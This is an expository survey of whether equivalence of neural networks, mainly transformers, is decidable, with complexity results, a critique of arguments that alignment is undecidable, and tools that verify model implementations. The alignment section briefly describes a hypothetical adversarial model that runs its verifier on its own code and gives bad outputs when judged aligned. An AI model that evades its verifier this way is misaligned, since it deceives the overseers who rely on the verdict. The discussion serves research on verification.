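Transformers, the networks behind language models, process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and apply the same weights at every position, so one set of weights defines an output for a string of any length. Two transformers can agree on every short string and still differ on a long one, so theorists ask whether they agree on strings of every length. Considering all lengths also lets theorists compare transformers with older models of computation and study whether a network trained on short strings will work on longer ones.

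Allowing inputs of any length makes equivalence harder to decide. The short certificates for ReLU networks rely on a fixed list of neurons. A transformer runs a copy of each neuron at every position, so the pattern of which neurons are on or off grows with the length of the string. The shortest string on which two transformers differ may be too long to write down.

### Attention and acceptance

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, and each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. The attention step computes a score for every pair of positions and uses the scores to pass information between positions. A mask can restrict attention to earlier positions. In the second step, a small ReLU network processes each position separately.

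There are several ways to turn scores into weights. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 2:

| Kind of attention | Weights | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | Every position counts, and higher scores count more |
| Average hard | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | Average over all positions with the highest score |
| Unique hard, rightmost | 0, 0, 1 | Copy one position with the highest score, the last if there is a tie |

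Practical transformers use softmax, and the other two are simplifications that make proofs easier. Unique hard attention can also break ties in favour of the leftmost position.

Most of the theory concerns transformers that accept or reject a string. Such a transformer takes the dot product of the final vector at the last position with a fixed weight vector, and accepts if the result is positive. Two of these transformers are equivalent if they accept the same strings. This is top-1 equivalence with two labels, over an input region that contains every string.

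### A problem that needs exponential memory

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether two unique-hard-attention transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. It contains PSPACE and NEXP.

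No polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two transformers are equivalent on inputs of any length. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and some problems that can be solved with exponential memory provably cannot be solved with polynomial memory. This result does not depend on an unproven assumption, whereas equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete and therefore hard only if P differs from NP. Under standard assumptions, deciding transformer equivalence takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which grows like 2^(2ⁿ).

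Bergsträßer and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough by translating each transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes strings with statements such as "some earlier token was an a". Unique hard attention copies one vector instead of averaging several, so the numbers inside the transformer stay short however long the string is, and only finitely many vectors can occur. The formula may be exponentially longer than the transformer's description, and comparing two formulas takes memory polynomial in their length, so the whole procedure uses exponential memory.

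### A small transformer that counts very far

The hardness proof uses the fact that a small transformer can check a very long calculation. A simplified version shows how. The string describes a grid with four columns, one row after another. Each cell consists of its column number in binary, a symbol, and the separator #. The first row is:

```
00 0 #   01 0 #   10 0 #   11 0* #
```

The symbols in each row form a four-bit number, which should be one higher than the number in the previous row. A star marks each bit that will flip in the next row, and 0* and 1* each count as one symbol.

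| Row | Column 00 | Column 01 | Column 10 | Column 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0* |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0* | 1* |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0* |
| 4 | 0 | 0* | 1* | 1* |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 16 | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1* |

The transformer accepts a string if it passes these checks:

1. From each cell to the next, the column number goes up by one, or from 11 back to 00.
2. The cell in column 11 always has a star. Any other cell has a star exactly when the cell to its right is 1*.
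3. A bit differs from the bit above it exactly when the one above has a star.
4. The first row contains only 0s, and the last row starts with 1*, which is possible only if all its bits are 1.

To compare a cell with the one above it, the transformer must find the most recent cell with the same column number. It uses the number of matching binary digits in the two column numbers as the attention score. For a cell in column 10, earlier cells in column 10 score 2, those in columns 00 and 11 score 1, and those in column 01 score 0. Every earlier row has one cell with a score of 2, and ties go to the rightmost cell, which is the most recent.

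The shortest accepted string has 16 rows of four cells, with four symbols per cell, which makes 256 symbols. Each extra digit in the column numbers doubles the number of columns and squares the number of rows:

| Digits n | Columns, 2ⁿ | Rows, 2^(2ⁿ) | Symbols in the shortest accepted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 962 billion |
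| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | about 2.2 × 10³¹² |

The size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n. It is not equivalent to a transformer that rejects every string, but for n = 5 the two agree on every string of fewer than 962 billion symbols. For n = 10, any string on which they differ has more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰).

Such a grid can record other calculations besides counting. Bergsträßer and colleagues use square tiles with a number on each side, where touching sides must match. A row of 2ⁿ tiles can describe a computer's memory at one moment, and the next row its memory one step later, because each step changes the memory in only one place. The transformer accepts exactly those strings that record a complete, successful run. Deciding whether such a run exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the emptiness problem, deciding whether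 the transformer accepts any string, is equally hard. Equivalence is at least as hard as emptiness, because a transformer accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects everything.

The construction depends on finding the most recent match. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the left, attention finds the first match instead. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one string is in NEXP.

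### Why finite automata are easier to compare

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is its current state, one of finitely many. To compare two automata, we can run them on the same string and track the pair of states they are in. Automata with 100 and 200 states have 20,000 possible pairs. If the automata differ, they differ on some string of fewer than 20,000 symbols, because a longer one would reach the same pair twice and we could cut out the part in between. The comparison therefore takes polynomial time.

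Unique-hard-attention transformers recognise fewer sets of strings than automata do. For example, none can check whether a string of a's has even length, which an automaton can do with two states. But transformers are harder to compare than automata because they describe some sets much more compactly. An automaton that accepts the same strings as the counting transformer needs more states than the shortest accepted string has symbols, so for n = 5 it needs over 962 billion states.

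We could still convert two transformers into automata and compare those. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the automata are at most doubly exponentially larger than the transformers. If two transformers differ, they therefore differ on some string of at most doubly exponential length, so we can prove that they are equivalent by checking every string up to that length and finding no difference.

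### Precision and undecidability

The result also depends on how many bits a transformer uses for each number. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that if this number of bits is fixed, an algorithm can decide whether a transformer accepts at least one string, but the problem is NEXP-hard. A fixed number of bits can distinguish only finitely many positions, so pieces can be cut out of a very long accepted string without changing the answer. Bergsträßer and colleagues later raised the lower bound to EXPSPACE, using transformers with masks but no positional encodings.

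If the number of bits can grow with the length of the string, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) for the emptiness problem of transformers with softmax or average hard attention. Their result holds even with only two attention layers and no masks or positional information, but it does not hold with one layer.

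Their proof uses averages to do multiplication. Suppose a string contains three a's, two b's, six c's and an end marker, which makes 12 positions, and the transformer has to check whether the number of a's times the number of b's equals the number of c's:

```
share of a's:                                      3/12
keep 3/12 at the b's, put 0 elsewhere, average:    2·(3/12)/12 = 6/144

share of c's:                                      6/12
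keep 6/12 at the end marker, 0 elsewhere, average: 1·(6/12)/12 = 6/144
```

The results match, so the equation holds. Repeating these steps gives any product of token counts, and adding products gives any polynomial p. The transformer accepts only if its output is positive, so it computes 1 − p². Because p is always an integer, this is positive only when p is 0. Dividing by the string length does not change the sign. Therefore, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, some transformer accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, a question known as Hilbert's tenth problem. So no algorithm can decide emptiness for these transformers.

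Equivalence is therefore undecidable too. An algorithm for equivalence could solve the emptiness problem by comparing any transformer with one that rejects every string.

This construction fails at fixed precision because the fractions shrink as the string grows and eventually round to 0. But the number of bits only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length, so strings of ordinary length need few bits.

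Even when equivalence is undecidable, we can find a difference between two transformers, if one exists, by trying all strings in order of length. If they are equivalent, the search never ends. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a given class of transformers, equivalence is decidable exactly when there is a computable limit on the length of the shortest string on which two transformers differ. With such a limit, we can test every string up to that length. Conversely, if we can decide equivalence, we can list all pairs of a given size, discard the equivalent ones, and find the shortest string that distinguishes each remaining pair. The longest of these strings gives the limit.

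Yang and colleagues prove that there is no computable limit on the input length needed to tell apart two-layer softmax transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If the transformers also round inside attention, checking inputs up to an exponential length is enough. Some differences appear only at that length. For instance, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that have at least 2ᵖ a's, so it differs from a transformer that rejects every string only on inputs at least 2ᵖ symbols long.

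### An older result about recurrent networks

Theorists had already found the same obstacle in recurrent networks, which read a string one token at a time. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, proved that equivalence is undecidable for recurrent ReLU networks that predict the next token. Their proof builds a network that simulates one step of an arbitrary program per token. While the program runs, the network gives "a" and "end of string" a probability of 1/2 each. In the step where the program halts, the probability of "end of string" rises to about 0.73. If and only if the program never halts, the network is equivalent to one that always gives both tokens a probability of 1/2. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide equivalence for all of these networks.

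These networks are idealised because their neurons can store fractions with any number of digits. If each of a recurrent network's D neurons stores only k bits, the network has at most 2^(kD) states. It is then a finite automaton, so the equivalence of two such networks is decidable.

### How closely the models match real transformers

Language models return probabilities for the next token instead of accepting or rejecting, but this does not make exact equivalence easier to decide. If we apply a ReLU to the total that decides acceptance, the output is 0 for every rejected string, so the function is 0 everywhere exactly when the transformer accepts nothing. The algorithms for acceptance do not automatically extend to probabilities. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates transformers with automata that assign a number to each string, but its method needs matrices whose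 size grows like the number of tokens to the power 2θ, where θ is a truncation parameter. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, this power is about 6 × 10¹⁸.

The simplified attention matters more, because unique-hard-attention transformers can express everything that fixed-precision softmax transformers can, and more. A hardness result for unique-hard-attention transformers therefore does not automatically apply to softmax transformers. For softmax transformers that round everywhere, the exponential limit from Yang and colleagues rules out pairs whose shortest distinguishing input is doubly exponentially long. Exact equivalence may therefore be easier to decide for these transformers, although an exponentially long string is still too long to find by trying every possibility.

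It is also unclear whether training ever produces the hard cases, which are transformers that theorists build to count exactly. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained softmax transformers to check whether the number of b's in a string is at most the number of a's raised to a power between 1 and 5. The networks were at least 99 percent accurate on strings of up to 500 tokens, the length they had trained on, and 94 to 97 percent accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 tokens. Training can evidently find rules of this kind, but a network that makes errors on strings longer than 500 tokens would not correctly complete a calculation with billions of steps.

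Software can already solve some cases of the undecidable problem. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) compare programs in C-RASP, a small language that counts tokens. C-RASP can express the same sets of strings as the transformers for which Yang and colleagues found no computable limit. They translate both programs into a language for embedded systems, give them the same input, and use an existing verifier to check whether they always return the same answer. Writing a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total on each benchmark, such as recognising balanced brackets. But nobody has a practical way to translate a trained transformer into C-RASP, so the method cannot yet compare two trained networks.

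Finally, a real language model has a limited context window and can read only finitely many strings, whereas undecidability requires infinitely many.

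## Whether Rice's theorem applies to a network with a bounded context window

Rice's theorem does not apply to networks that have a bounded context window and use a fixed number of bits for each value, though people often cite it to argue that nobody can prove what an AI system will do. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Equivalence to a given program is such a property, so if the theorem applied to these networks, no general method could decide whether two of them are equivalent. The difficulty with these networks is instead how long a proof may take.

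### What Rice proved

Rice's theorem is about programs in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express every algorithm, as Python could if computers had unlimited memory. Each program computes a partial function, which has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever. A property of these functions is non-trivial if at least one computable partial function has it and at least one does not. In modern terms, the theorem is that for every non-trivial property P, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function it computes has P. Rice stated it for the sets of whole numbers that programs can list.

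The usual proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input i, whether M eventually stops on i. Suppose we had a checker for P. We can assume that the function with no values at all lacks P, because otherwise we could check for the opposite property. Choose a program q whose function has P, and for any M and i write this program:

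```
new(x):
    run M on i and ignore the result
    return q(x)
```

If M stops on i, the new program computes the same function as q and has P. If M runs forever, the new program never returns anything and lacks P. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether M stops on i, which no algorithm can do for every M and i.

Rice's theorem applies to program equivalence because computing the same function as a given program f is a property that some programs have and others lack. So no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is equivalent to f, even if f just returns 0 for every input.

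The theorem has two conditions. First, P must depend only on the function and not on how the program computes it. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives an example of a property the theorem doesn't cover, which is whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776. We can decide this by running the machine for seven steps. The theorem also doesn't cover whether two networks have the same weights. Second, the checker must handle every program in a Turing-complete language. The proof depends on this because the new program must be able to run any M for as long as M takes.

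### Comparing every output

A network with a bounded window performs a limited number of operations on each input, so it cannot run an arbitrary program M to the end. It could simulate M for, say, a million steps, but we can decide whether M stops within a million steps by running it. The proof of Rice's theorem therefore fails for these networks.

A simple algorithm decides whether two of them are equivalent:

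1. List every string of tokens that fits in the window.
2. Run both networks on each string.
3. If their outputs ever differ, report that string as a counterexample. Otherwise, report that the networks are equivalent.

The list is finite and every run ends, so the algorithm always finishes with the right answer. The same method works for epsilon-equivalence and for both kinds of top-1 equivalence. It requires a fixed order of operations, since rounding could otherwise make one network produce different outputs for the same input.

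Equivalence is undecidable for programs that accept every whole number as input, even if they always finish. For any program M and input i, let g(n) be 1 if M stops on i within n steps and 0 otherwise. We can always compute g(n) in finite time. But g is equivalent to the constant function 0 exactly when M never stops on i, so a general test for equivalence would solve the halting problem. Rice made a related point in 1953, that the properties of the sets that programs list remain undecidable even if we consider only programs that always return a value. Limiting programs to a finite number of inputs does not by itself make equivalence decidable either, because a program with a single input may still run forever.

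The algorithm is far too slow to use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length strings to test. If there were one computer for every atom in the observable universe, and each had tested a trillion strings per second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about 10¹¹⁰ by now.

### A short certificate for a difference

We can derive a much better upper bound on the difficulty than this count gives. If two networks with a window of n tokens are not equivalent, they differ on some string of at most n tokens. With 100,000 possible tokens, each token takes 17 bits to write down, so a string of 1,000 tokens takes 17,000 bits. To check that the networks differ on the string, we run each network on it once, which takes polynomial time. The string is therefore a short certificate that the networks are not equivalent, so equivalence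 is in coNP.

This derivation also covers delta-top-1 equivalence. The exponentials in softmax are an obstacle for real-valued networks, but here they produce a rounded number that we can compare with δ.

The size of the problem has to include every position in the window. A window length of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but a certificate may need a million tokens, which is exponential in the number of digits. Counting every position is reasonable for language models because the weights take up much more space than the window. A billion 16-bit weights take 16 billion bits, while a million tokens take 17 million.

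We can check the derivation against a theorem that Sälzer and colleagues proved in 2024. They studied the problem of deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one string of at most n tokens. If every position counts towards the input size, this problem is NP-complete for a class of transformers with average hard attention and sufficiently expressive positional encodings. If only the digits of n count, it is NEXP-complete. Their upper bounds, like our derivation, rely on guessing a string and running the transformer on it. As with strings of any length, equivalence is at least as hard as deciding that a transformer accepts nothing. Equivalence is therefore coNP-hard for this class when every position counts, and the derivation above gives the matching upper bound, so it is coNP-complete.

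Sälzer and colleagues say that it is unclear whether their hardness results carry over to softmax attention. With a bounded window, we can encode a SAT formula in a softmax transformer directly:

1. The token at position i is 1 if variable i is true and 0 if it is false.
2. In the first layer, a ReLU network uses the position to put this bit into coordinate i of a vector.
3. In the second layer, all attention scores are equal, so softmax averages the vectors. Coordinate i of the average is positive exactly when variable i is true.
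4. A ReLU network turns the positive averages into 1s and checks the clauses.

This transformer accepts some string exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so equivalence is coNP-hard for softmax transformers too. The required precision, in bits, grows only logarithmically with the window's length.

### Inputs that are real numbers

Equivalence is decidable when the set of possible inputs is finite, but a finite set isn't necessary. ReLU networks over the real numbers have infinitely many possible inputs, even on a small box, so we can't try them all. Their equivalence is still decidable, because their units have only finitely many on/off patterns to check.

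The argument fails for activation functions without linear pieces, such as the sigmoid and tanh, which contain exponentials. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) links the verification of such networks to a question by the logician Alfred Tarski. Around 1950, Tarski published an algorithm that decides the truth of any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements can also contain eˣ. The question was still open in 2023, but in the 1990s Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

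Isac and colleagues study network verification, which means deciding whether some input and its output satisfy given conditions. They consider networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a rarer function defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1). They prove that an algorithm exists for verifying all such networks if and only if one exists for Tarski's question.

One direction is a translation. The sigmoid equation y = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) becomes (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, which is a statement of Tarski's kind. The other direction is harder, because a network can multiply a variable by a constant but has no direct way to multiply two variables. Logarithms solve this problem, since ln(a·b) = ln(a) + ln(b) for positive a and b. For x between 0 and 1, the logarithm comes from combining three activation functions:

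```
inverse sigmoid of x:      ln(x) − ln(1 − x)
twice the inverse tanh:    ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
NLReLU of x:               ln(1 + x)
```

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third cancels everything except ln(x). Only this second direction needs NLReLU. For networks with just ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a "yes" to Tarski's question would give a verification algorithm, but the proof doesn't show what would follow from a "no".

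If verification is decidable for sigmoid networks, then so is exact equivalence, because we can join two networks into one and ask whether their outputs ever differ. The converse does not follow, since equivalence might be easier to decide than verification in general. Tolerating a small error makes the problem easier. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that deciding whether a network's output reaches a threshold is NP-complete if the answer may be off by a chosen tolerance. An algorithm can therefore prove that two sigmoid networks are close when their largest difference is clearly below ε, but cases exactly on the boundary remain an open question.

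Exponentials are also why the algorithm for bounded windows needs fixed precision. In exact arithmetic, a transformer's outputs would contain nested exponentials. Computing two such outputs to more and more digits would eventually reveal any difference, but it could never prove them equal, so we would need some other proof. Fixed-precision outputs have finitely many digits, so we can always check whether they are equal.

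### Finite versions of Rice's theorem

A network with fixed precision and a bounded window is equivalent to a Boolean circuit, which computes with bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. Every property of a circuit's function is decidable, because we can try all its inputs. Theorists have therefore looked for versions of Rice's theorem in which such properties are hard to decide rather than undecidable.

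Some non-trivial properties of circuits are easy to check. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, mention the property of giving the same output on all 0s as on all 1s, which we can check with two runs. For arbitrary programs, even this property is undecidable, because a run may never end.

In *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, Borchert and Stephan (1996) studied counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make a circuit return 1. Each set A of whole numbers defines one such property, which a circuit has if its count is in A. The property is non-trivial if A is neither empty nor the set of all whole numbers. They proved that every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard. UP contains the problems in NP whose "yes" instances have exactly one certificate each. A fast test for any non-trivial counting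 property would, for example, give a fast way to factor large numbers.

Hemaspaandra and Rothe strengthened the result. For every non-trivial A, at least one of these three statements is true:

| Class that reduces to the counting problem | When the proof gives this class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| coNP | A is finite | The circuit always returns 0, so A = {0} |
| NP | A contains all but finitely many numbers | The circuit returns 1 at least once |
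| Const | A and its complement are both infinite | The circuit returns 1 for an even number of inputs |

Const is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may ask a constant number of questions of the form "how many certificates does this instance have?", where the answers never exceed a fixed limit. It contains UP. Impagliazzo and colleagues report that later work by Hemaspaandra and Thakur led to a version with NP-hardness.

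Suppose A is finite, and let a be its largest number. Given any circuit c that returns 1 for k inputs, we can build a larger circuit that returns 1 for exactly k + a inputs. If k = 0, the new count is a, which is in A. Otherwise the count is greater than a and therefore outside A. A test for A would thus decide whether c is satisfiable. If A contains all but finitely many numbers, the same argument works with the largest number outside A. If A and its complement are both infinite, we can choose a number a in A such that a + 1 is not in A, but a + 2 may be in A again. The argument then works only if c has at most one satisfying input, which is why UP appears in the theorem.

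Circuit equivalence belongs in the first row of the table. If we join two circuits into one that returns 1 whenever their outputs differ, the original circuits are equivalent exactly when the number of inputs on which it returns 1 is 0. So by the finite version of Rice's theorem, equivalence is decidable but coNP-hard, which matches the result of the certificate argument.

Another finite version of Rice's theorem is the Black-Box Hypothesis, which Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced as the "Scaled-down Rice's Theorem" conjecture. It states that if we can efficiently decide a property by reading a circuit, we can also decide it efficiently by running the circuit on inputs we choose, knowing only its maximum size. Without reading the circuit, we need about 2ⁿ runs to establish that it returns 0 for all n-bit inputs, so the hypothesis would imply P ≠ NP. It was still open in 2017, although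 Barak and colleagues had disproved a variant of it under a standard cryptographic assumption.

If the hypothesis is true, no method that reads the weights can be fast in the worst case for properties that are hard to test by running the network. Reading the weights can still help with particular networks, such as the earlier one with the narrow spike.

### When undecidability returns

A network with a bounded window can be part of a larger system with unbounded memory. Suppose a program runs the network in a loop and lets it read and write files. At each step, the network receives its current state and one stored symbol, and it outputs a new state, a new symbol and a direction to move along the file, as the control unit of a Turing machine does. A machine with 10 states and 4 symbols needs a table of 40 rows, which a small network can store. If the files can grow without limit, such systems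 can run every algorithm, and Rice's theorem applies to them. Unlimited context has a similar effect, as in the undecidability proof by Sälzer and colleagues for transformers with two attention layers.

The undecidable question is about the whole system, but the network inside the loop has finitely many inputs, so its equivalence to another network is still decidable. If two networks give the same output for every possible window, we can swap one for the other without changing what the system does, provided that everything else stays the same, including any random choices. A proof that the networks are equivalent therefore covers runs of any length. But two systems can also behave identically when their networks are not equivalent, for instance because the windows on which the networks differ never occur. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two such systems behave identically.

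Physical computers have finite memory, so the systems that run on them are decidable in principle. A system with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states. If it receives no new input and takes more than 2ᵇ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. To decide whether it stops, we can simulate it and count its steps. The simulation may take an enormous amount of time, but it needs little more than twice the original system's memory, with b bits for the state, about b bits for the counter and a small amount of working space.

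A limit on the number of steps makes the problem easier. If a system must stop after T steps, and T counts towards the problem's size, its behaviour on any given input takes polynomial time to check. An input on which two such systems differ is then again a short certificate that they are not equivalent.

### Arguments that alignment is undecidable

Several papers use Rice's theorem to argue that no one can verify whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) represents the designers' intention as a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output for a given input. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned if the judge is non-trivial.

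The paper illustrates the proof with an adversarial model that runs the verifier on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives a bad output, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only good ones, so the verifier is wrong either way. But the model must run the verifier to the end, which a bounded network cannot do if the verifier tries every input. The verifier would have to run the network 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ times, while the network can perform only a fixed number of operations per run.

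Melo and colleagues anticipate the objection that real computers are finite. They reply that to verify a finite computer "one would need a much bigger computer", then an even bigger one to verify that computer, and so on. This argument is about resources and does not show that the problem is undecidable. It also overstates the memory needed, since simulating a system and counting its steps takes only about twice as much memory as the system has. The time can be prohibitive, but only exhaustive checking always takes that long. VeryDiff, for example, can prove a claim for all the inputs in a box with a single calculation. We also don't need a bigger computer to check the verifier, because we can prove its code correct once, as we would for any other program.

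The paper itself describes the decidable case: a feed-forward network with L input bits has only 2ᴸ possible inputs, so the judge could check the output for each one. Melo and colleagues recommend that developers build systems that always stop, from components with proven properties, which is a milder position than their title suggests. One of their designs runs the judge on every output and replaces any rejected output with one that the judge accepts. The complete system then satisfies the judge whatever the network computes, as long as the network and the judge always finish. This proves only that the outputs satisfy the judge, and writing a judge that captures human intentions is a separate problem.

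In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting systems to finite machines does not solve the problem. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order logic statement is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a graph. For any program, we can write a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program stops, because the structure can record the whole run. The run may have any length, so the structures we would have to search have no size limit.

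Each structure is finite, but there are infinitely many of them. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether a property holds in any one fixed structure. Two given networks with given windows are such a fixed case, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not make their equivalence undecidable. The paper adds that checking even a fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, but that result covers all statements in an expressive logic. Equivalence of bounded networks is one particular question, and it is in coNP. The paper also concludes that no subexponential method exists if P ≠ PSPACE, but this assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

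The argument is stronger for systems that rewrite their own code without any limit on size. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether its next version will keep a given property. Developers could still run a new version only if they find a proof that it keeps the property. This method is sound, but it is incomplete because they would reject some versions that have the property.

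Two other papers distinguish bounded from unbounded systems more explicitly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Agarwal's result that verifying alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. Großmann notes that these worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that no filter can enforce an undecidable policy without errors if a model can produce every finite string, but notes that exact enforcement remains possible when output length is bounded.

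### One system and a class of systems

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it does not make any single system impossible to verify. A problem is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every instance correctly. For one pair of programs, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", so a program that always prints that answer decides the instance. We may not know which answer is correct, and finding out requires proving something about that pair.

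Rice made this distinction in the original paper, remarking that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For example, we can prove that two programs are equivalent if they are identical or differ only in their variable names, and we don't need an algorithm that works for all programs to do so.

Some individual pairs lack a proof of equivalence, but this limit is different from the one in Rice's theorem. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer can list, cannot prove some true statements. For any such axioms, there are programs that never stop, although the axioms cannot prove that they never stop. If the function g from earlier is built from such a program, it is equivalent to the constant function 0, but the axioms cannot prove this either. Networks with fixed precision and a bounded window do not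 have this problem. If two of them are equivalent, a complete table of their inputs and outputs proves it, although the table may have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows.

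## Whether equivalence proofs can reach language models

Engineers who work with language models may want to know whether two programs that run the same weights compute the same function, or whether two models with different weights, such as an original and a fine-tuned copy, agree. Software already compares programs for models with hundreds of billions of parameters (weights and biases). For models with different weights, the largest networks in the experiments described so far are about a hundred thousand times smaller.

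### Two programs for the same weights

Popular models have several implementations. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains a reference version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, and vLLM, a library for serving models to many users, contains a faster one. Both load the same weights, but they store some in different layouts, divide the calculation into different steps, and sometimes merge many steps into one program for the graphics processor. A mistake in such code often makes the model give worse answers without causing a crash.

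*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presented EMERGE, which compares two implementations through their computation graphs. Each node in these graphs is an input, a weight matrix or an operation, and each arrow carries the result of one node to another. EMERGE puts both graphs into an e-graph, a data structure that groups nodes of equal value into classes. The two implementations count as equivalent once their output nodes are in the same class.

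For part of GPT-2, the procedure works like this:

1. EMERGE matches the inputs. Both programs receive the same tokens, but they store one weight matrix with rows and columns swapped. EMERGE adds a node for the swapped version (the transpose) and merges it with the matching matrix.
2. It merges any two nodes that apply the same operation to equal inputs. This step alone matches the first part of the two graphs, up to a normalisation layer.
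3. It runs both programs on an example and looks for unmerged nodes with matching values. One such pair is an operation called addmm in Transformers and one called linear in vLLM.
4. It proposes a rewrite rule that would explain the match, checks the rule, merges the nodes and returns to step 2.

The rule for this pair is:

```
linear(a, transpose(c), b)  =  addmm(b, a, c)
```

Both sides of the rule compute a·c + b. Another rule covers a matrix that one program cuts into pieces of width 512 and the other cuts into three equal pieces. The results match only if the matrix is 1,536 wide, so EMERGE attaches that condition to the rule. A third rule equates the separate attention steps in Transformers with a single attention program in vLLM. EMERGE can reuse all of these rules in later layers.

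The solver Z3 can prove rules about simple arithmetic or about rearranging numbers, such as the one for cutting the matrix. For operations that are too complex for Z3, or whose inner workings the graph does not show, EMERGE only tests the rule on random inputs, which is how it accepted the addmm and attention rules. A rule that fails on rare inputs could pass such a test, so a verdict of "equivalent" that depends on tested rules is strong evidence but not a proof.

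Zhan and colleagues tried EMERGE on 13 known bugs in the two libraries. It detected 10 and traced 6 of them to the exact operation. An earlier tool that compares execution traces detected 7. Two of the three bugs EMERGE missed were in code branches that the example inputs never reached, and the third was in the weight-loading code, which is outside the graph. EMERGE also found eight new problems, all of which developers confirmed. In one, vLLM left out a scaling step that the model Qwen1 needs for long texts. The outputs differed only when the input exceeded a certain length, so a test on short prompts would have missed it.

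On correct pairs, EMERGE took between 11 seconds for a GPT-2 model and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters.

### Models divided among many chips

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide their matrices across several. Two chips can multiply (1, 2) by a column containing 3 and 4 by separately computing 1·3 = 3 and 2·4 = 8. A communication step then adds the results to get 11. If the program skips this step or performs it twice, the calculation continues with a wrong number.

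Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, built Scalify to check that a divided model computes the same function as the undivided one. It also uses e-graphs, with rules for operations such as the split multiplication. It verified models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 within minutes on an ordinary machine. It detected 17 of 19 bugs that the researchers reproduced from earlier studies and found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software.

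Scalify can catch bugs that leave a table of numbers with the right shape but its entries in the wrong order. For example, a table with the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) can be turned into a three-by-two table in two ways. Refilling it row by row gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), while swapping rows and columns gives (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). Checking shapes alone would not distinguish these results, so Scalify tracks where each entry ends up.

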